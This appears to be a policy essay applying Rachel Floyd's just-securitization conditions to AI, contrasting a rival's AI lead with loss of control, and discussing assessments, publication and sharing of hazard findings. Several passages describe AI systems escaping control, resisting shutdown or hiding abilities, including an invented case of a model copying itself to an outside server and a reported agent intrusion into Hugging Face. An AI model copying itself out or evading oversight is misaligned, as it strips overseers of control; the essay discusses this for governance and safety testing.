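The objections apply less well to a rival that does intend harm. Floyd (2019), in *States, last resort and the obligation to securitize*, calls a general preference for desecuritization impractical when a threat is real. Wæver advises asking officials why they call something a security issue. They will usually answer that it is one, and he can't show that they are wrong, because his theory doesn't address whether threats are real. A threat can also be real without an enemy. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Floyd uses governments' responses to Covid-19 to show that emergency measures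 aren't reserved for deliberate threats such as terrorism.

### Floyd's conditions

Floyd borrowed from the just war tradition, in which philosophers and lawyers have argued for centuries about when a war is justified. By securitization she means more than alarming speeches. She means measures that most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable, largely because of the harm they do or risk. Floyd, Loader and colleagues (2022), in *The morality of security*, a symposium on her book of the same name, give her five conditions for starting:

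1. A real danger threatens the survival or essential character of something, and the danger is likely enough.
2. The thing in danger deserves protection. People always do. A state does only if it meets its people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders, and Floyd adds in a footnote that only democracies qualify.
3. Officials sincerely intend to protect what they say they are protecting.
4. They expect the measures to do more good than harm, counting only the good of dealing with the threat.
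5. The measures have a better chance of working than less harmful alternatives.

Officials who meet all five conditions may take emergency measures, but Floyd thinks they have a duty to do so only if they have already tried the alternatives at least once and failed. She rejects a stricter rule that they must exhaust every alternative, because a government can always try diplomacy one more time.

She also limits what officials may do during an emergency. They should aim only at the threat, do as little harm as possible and respect certain human rights, and they must stop once the threat is gone. The June order that cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models looks doubtful by these standards. It covered every foreign national, including those on Anthropic's staff, and they can hardly all have posed whatever danger officials had in mind.

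### Two fears, two answers

Floyd's conditions weren't written for AI, but they help to separate two fears that people often run together.

| Condition | A rival may gain decisive AI first | Frontier systems may escape control |
|---|---|---|
| Real threat | AI must give a decisive advantage, the rival must get it first, and it must use it to conquer or coerce | Someone must build a system that can evade control, the system must do so, and nobody must be able to stop it |
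| Deserves protection | A democracy does, but an autocracy doesn't | Everyone does |
| Right intention | Doubtful if the people raising the alarm want contracts or lighter rules | Doubtful if they want rules that keep out competitors |
| More good than harm | Likely for guarding laboratories, much less so for a crash programme | Likely for tests and monitoring, less certain for a pause by one country |
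| Better than the alternatives | Hard to show for a crash programme while export controls and laboratory security can still improve | Hard to show while legislators have barely tried ordinary law |

Both fears depend on a chain of events. If an official gives each of the three steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, the whole chain has a 12.5% chance. Floyd wants the probability to be "sufficiently high" but doesn't give a figure here, so two honest people could agree on 12.5% and still disagree about whether that is high enough.

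Under Floyd's condition about who deserves protection, Chinese officials couldn't justify emergency measures to protect their one-party state from American AI, however real the danger, though they could justify measures to protect Chinese people. That may be sound ethics, but Chinese leaders won't accept it, and an American government that relied on it wouldn't reassure them. Loss of control over AI avoids this problem because it threatens people everywhere.

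The answers differ most on whether the measures do more good than harm. Suppose a crash programme would cut the chance of a rival's victory by five percentage points but raise the chance of a disastrous accident by four. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the programme does slightly more good than harm. If the rival's victory is only half as bad, the benefit is equivalent to cutting the accident risk by 2.5 points, which doesn't offset the four-point increase. Faster growth can't make up the difference, because Floyd counts only the good of dealing with the threat.

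A pause by one country could make an accident less likely but a rival's victory more likely. Many measures against loss of control don't require a pause, though. For example, a government can require laboratories to test whether their models resist being turned off, which would give a rival little help. Emergency measures whose main purpose is speed are the hardest to justify.

Floyd distinguishes threats that an agent intends (such as a rival's attack), threats with no agent behind them (such as an asteroid), and threats that are side effects of what people do. Loss of control is mostly a side effect, and developers who ignored warnings about it would be guilty of what Floyd calls "harmful neglect". An AI company can still change course, and a government can persuade, fine or sue it, so it is harder to show that emergency measures are the only option than it would be for an asteroid.

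On present evidence, narrow steps would meet Floyd's conditions more easily than a general emergency would. Shutting down a model that had escaped would probably meet them, but a crash programme to beat China probably wouldn't, unless analysts had much better evidence that China was close to a decisive advantage and meant to use it.

### Can anyone use the conditions in a crisis?

Ian Loader, a criminologist who contributed to Floyd and colleagues' symposium, doubts that frightened officials will work through a list of principles. They may also deny that they are securitizing anything. Floyd replies that there is often more time than people think. In Britain, two weeks passed between Boris Johnson first telling people with coronavirus symptoms to stay at home and the lockdown becoming law.

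An escaped AI model might leave less than two weeks to decide whether a security framing is justified. That is a good reason to debate the conditions for one before a decision is urgent.

Fiona de Londras, a law professor, raised a problem that seems more serious for AI. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1373, which required states to make permanent changes to their counterterrorism laws. The UN's counterterrorism bodies have temporary mandates, but the Council always renews them. De Londras asked how a theory about exceptions could judge measures that nobody had meant to be temporary. Floyd conceded the point and agreed that scholars also need an ethics for security as ongoing management.

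### What risk management costs

Most proposals for treating AI as a risk involve this kind of lasting management. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells want governments to handle AI through conventional policymaking without routinely securitizing it. Under this approach, regulators can tighten or relax a rule as evidence comes in, and they don't have to name an enemy, so a rival has less to react to.

Paul Roe, another contributor to the symposium, argues that security can mean managing a threat or transforming the relationship that produces it, not just eliminating the threat. With AI, sabotaging a rival's data centre would eliminate a threat, while guarding one's own laboratories would manage one. Transformation would mean changing relations between the two countries so that neither feared what the other would do with a lead. This is the most attractive option, but it is also the one officials know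 least about how to achieve.

The drawback of management is that it may never end. If a government started monitoring who asks AI models about dangerous viruses, it would be hard to say when it could safely stop. People would keep feeling vaguely that something might go wrong.

Risk management can also produce too little urgency. For years before 2020, the British government listed pandemic influenza among the most serious risks facing the country. Officials wrote plans for it and tested them in a 2016 exercise called Cygnus. The exercise showed that the plans weren't good enough, but the government failed to act on many of its lessons before Covid-19 arrived. In 2024 the official Covid-19 inquiry found that Britain had been ill prepared and had planned for the wrong pandemic.

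A government could reduce both problems by setting expiry dates for monitoring powers and agreeing in advance on what counts as an emergency. For example, if a model copied itself out of a laboratory, officials might get the power to disconnect data centres for 30 days, after which the legislature would have to vote on whether to renew it. Legislators often renew such powers without much thought, as the counterterrorism case suggests, so an expiry date is a modest safeguard.

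Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, wants to keep the urgency of a security framing but protect humanity instead of the nation. He argues that treating climate change as a national security issue encourages states to prepare against each other and adapt at home, when they need to cut emissions together. He would involve the UN Security Council because it can order states to act. On AI, the Council could not act without the consent of the United States and China, since each has a veto. They would therefore have to settle the hardest part of the negotiation before the Council could help. Hobson and Corry's worry about who speaks for humanity would also remain.

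### What the person commissioning an assessment can change

Analysts tend to describe whatever danger they are asked about, so whoever commissions an assessment has a lot of influence. The Federation of American Scientists suggests questions to ask of any AI policy proposal, including what evidence would count against the claim, whether that evidence is likely to arrive in time to change course, and whether the relevant actors are humans, AI systems or both. These questions would work equally well as instructions to analysts.

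One option is to order separate papers on adversary threats and shared hazards. Accidents are then less likely to be neglected in favor of a rival's plans, as they were in the 2025 American assessment. Britain did something similar before the Bletchley summit, publishing one paper on the security risks of generative AI up to 2025 and another in which government scientists considered where frontier AI might lead, including loss of control. The drawback is that some dangers belong in both papers. For example, a model stolen by a spy is an adversary threat, but it is also a shared hazard if it starts acting on its own. Busy leaders may also read only the paper on adversaries, so somebody needs to write a page that covers both.

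The commissioner can also say who needs protecting, since analysts at a national agency will otherwise assume that it is the nation. In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of dangers to human civilization, which RAND researchers published in 2024. It covered AI alongside asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Listed with those dangers, AI looks much less like a Chinese weapon. Saying that humanity needs protecting also makes Floyd's condition about sincere intentions easier to check, because readers can compare the stated purpose with the measures that follow. But the officials who receive such an assessment still answer to one country's voters, and they may not have a budget for protecting anyone else.

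### Looking at home as well

Analysts could also judge their own country's hazards by the same standard as the rival's. This addresses Wæver's worry that a country will overlook its own contribution to a danger, and could help leaders understand why a rival is nervous. Officials did this in Nixon's 1969 review of biological weapons, when they asked what American weapons were good for and what might go wrong with them. The Commerce Department also ran Chinese and American models through the same tests when it evaluated DeepSeek, though its aim was to find problems with the Chinese ones.

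Foreign-intelligence agencies often can't lawfully investigate companies at home, so a civilian institute would probably have to do the domestic half of the work. A president who has called American AI the best in the world may also dislike a finding that it is about as hard to control as China's.

### Publishing without losing the doubts

An unclassified version of an assessment lets outsiders correct mistakes and makes it harder for politicians to quote only the alarming parts. American intelligence agencies already publish one every year. But two earlier cases show that publication can help or harm, depending on what analysts leave out.

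In October 2002 the CIA released a public paper on Iraq's weapons. The classified estimate behind it included dissents and phrases such as "we judge", but the public version dropped many of these, so guesses looked like facts. The Senate Intelligence Committee criticized the omissions in 2004, after the invasion.

In December 2007 US intelligence agencies published their main judgements on Iran, including, with high confidence, that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. President George W. Bush later wrote that this had tied his hands on military action. Critics complained that publishing such a reassuring judgement also weakened the case for sanctions while Iran was still enriching uranium.

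Confidence is hard to state clearly because people can agree on a phrase and mean different odds by it. In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write the estimate, asked the colleagues who had agreed to that wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

A useful judgement about a technology race would include how far behind the rival is, at what, and how good the evidence is. "China is catching up" could describe a gap of two months or two years. "Three to nine months behind in writing software, with moderate confidence, and we don't know about military uses" would give leaders less excuse to imagine the worst. The September 1961 estimate of Soviet missiles did this reasonably well by giving a range and recording the Air Force's dissent.

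Precise estimates could still make a race more dangerous if two rivals are in fact almost level, as some of the formal models predict. They may also reveal how analysts got their information. A government might therefore publish its doubts about a large or small gap but keep its best estimate secret. This is less satisfying than full openness but probably safer in a close race.

### Telling the rival what went wrong

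Sharing hazard findings with a rival can prevent accidents that would hurt both countries. It can also show each side that the other has the same worries. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon official John McNaughton gave a public speech about American safeguards against the accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, hoping that the Soviets would adopt similar ones. The United States gained from sharing this information even though the Soviet Union was its main enemy, because a Soviet accident could have killed Americans.

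AI findings are harder to share. A description of how a model escaped may show what the model can do, and someone could use it to make another model escape. It might also help a rival fix a weakness that spies hoped to exploit. Officials can start by sharing methods, such as how to test whether a model is hiding its abilities, since these give away less than the results. The dialogue that Scott Bessent described in November was to begin with a comparison of testing methods, so the two governments seem to have reached the same conclusion.

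### An assessment that many countries helped write

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* combines several of these choices. Governments commissioned the series at Bletchley in 2023, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. An advisory panel with members from over 30 countries and international organizations, including China, commented on drafts.

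The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI and sorts its dangers into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and effects on society as a whole. It doesn't assess which country is ahead or recommend particular policies. It describes where experts disagree, including about how likely loss of control is. Anyone can read the text and check its references, so Chinese and American officials can start from the same evidence without trusting each other's intelligence agencies. The report is about as close as governments have come to the common knowledge they need to cooperate.

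The International AI Safety Report's openness also limits it. The report relies on published research and what companies choose to disclose, so it can't assess a secret military programme or an unreleased model that nobody has mentioned. An intelligence agency might know about both. A yearly report can also easily miss what changes between editions, which is why Bengio's team published two shorter updates in late 2025. The February edition said that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though this wasn't the kind of permanent loss of control the report meant.

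The United States backed the first edition of Bengio's report but not the second, and nobody can make a government endorse the findings or act on them. At the UN's climate panel, governments approve the summary of each report line by line. This is slow and can make the wording worse, but a government that has argued over every line finds it harder to disown the result. Bengio's arrangement protects the scientists' independence but doesn't commit governments to the findings in the same way. No evidence yet shows that the report has made any government less worried about a rival, so for now it is a better model for describing shared hazards than for easing rivalry.

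### One finding, two wordings

The following example is invented. Analysts in Country A learn that a laboratory in Country B tested an unreleased AI model 40 times. In three of the tests, the model copied itself to an outside server without being told to. The laboratory deleted the copies and continued training. A laboratory in Country A has run the same test on a similar model, which copied itself in two of 40 runs.

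The analysts could write this up as a threat judgement:

> Country B is developing an AI system that can spread through computer networks without human help. Its armed forces could use such a system against our infrastructure within a year.

Or they could write a hazard judgement:

> An AI model in Country B copied itself to an outside server in three of 40 tests. We have no evidence that anyone intended this. A similar model in our own country copied itself in two of 40 tests. An escaped copy of either model could damage both countries.

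The analysts could defend every sentence in both versions, but the threat version doesn't mention the lack of intent or the domestic result. It also presents a failure in a test as a capability an army might want.

Leaders who read the threat version will probably classify the finding and ask their cyber forces to prepare an attack on the laboratory. They may also ask their own laboratories for a model that can do the same, and the military would then be paying for something engineers were trying to remove as a fault. Country B then notices someone probing the laboratory's network and stops publishing safety tests, which Country A's analysts report as a sign that Country B has something to hide.

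Leaders who read the hazard version are more likely to make their own laboratories run the test and watch for unexpected traffic leaving their networks. They might also ask Country B how it found and deleted the copies. Country B would have little reason to object to these steps and good reason to take similar ones.

The hazard version also makes the numbers easier to interpret. With only 40 tests, the true rate for Country B's model could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%, so the difference between three copies and two means almost nothing. A leader who saw only Country B's three copies might think it was ahead in building something dangerous.

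But the hazard version could be badly wrong. If Country B's army had secretly ordered a model that spreads by itself, a friendly question would reveal what Country A knew and perhaps expose its source. The analysts should estimate the chance that the model is a weapon, say 10%, and list the evidence that would change their minds, such as military funding or tests against a copy of Country A's power grid. Meanwhile, Country A can block the route its own model used to get out, which makes sense whether Country B had an accident or is building a weapon.
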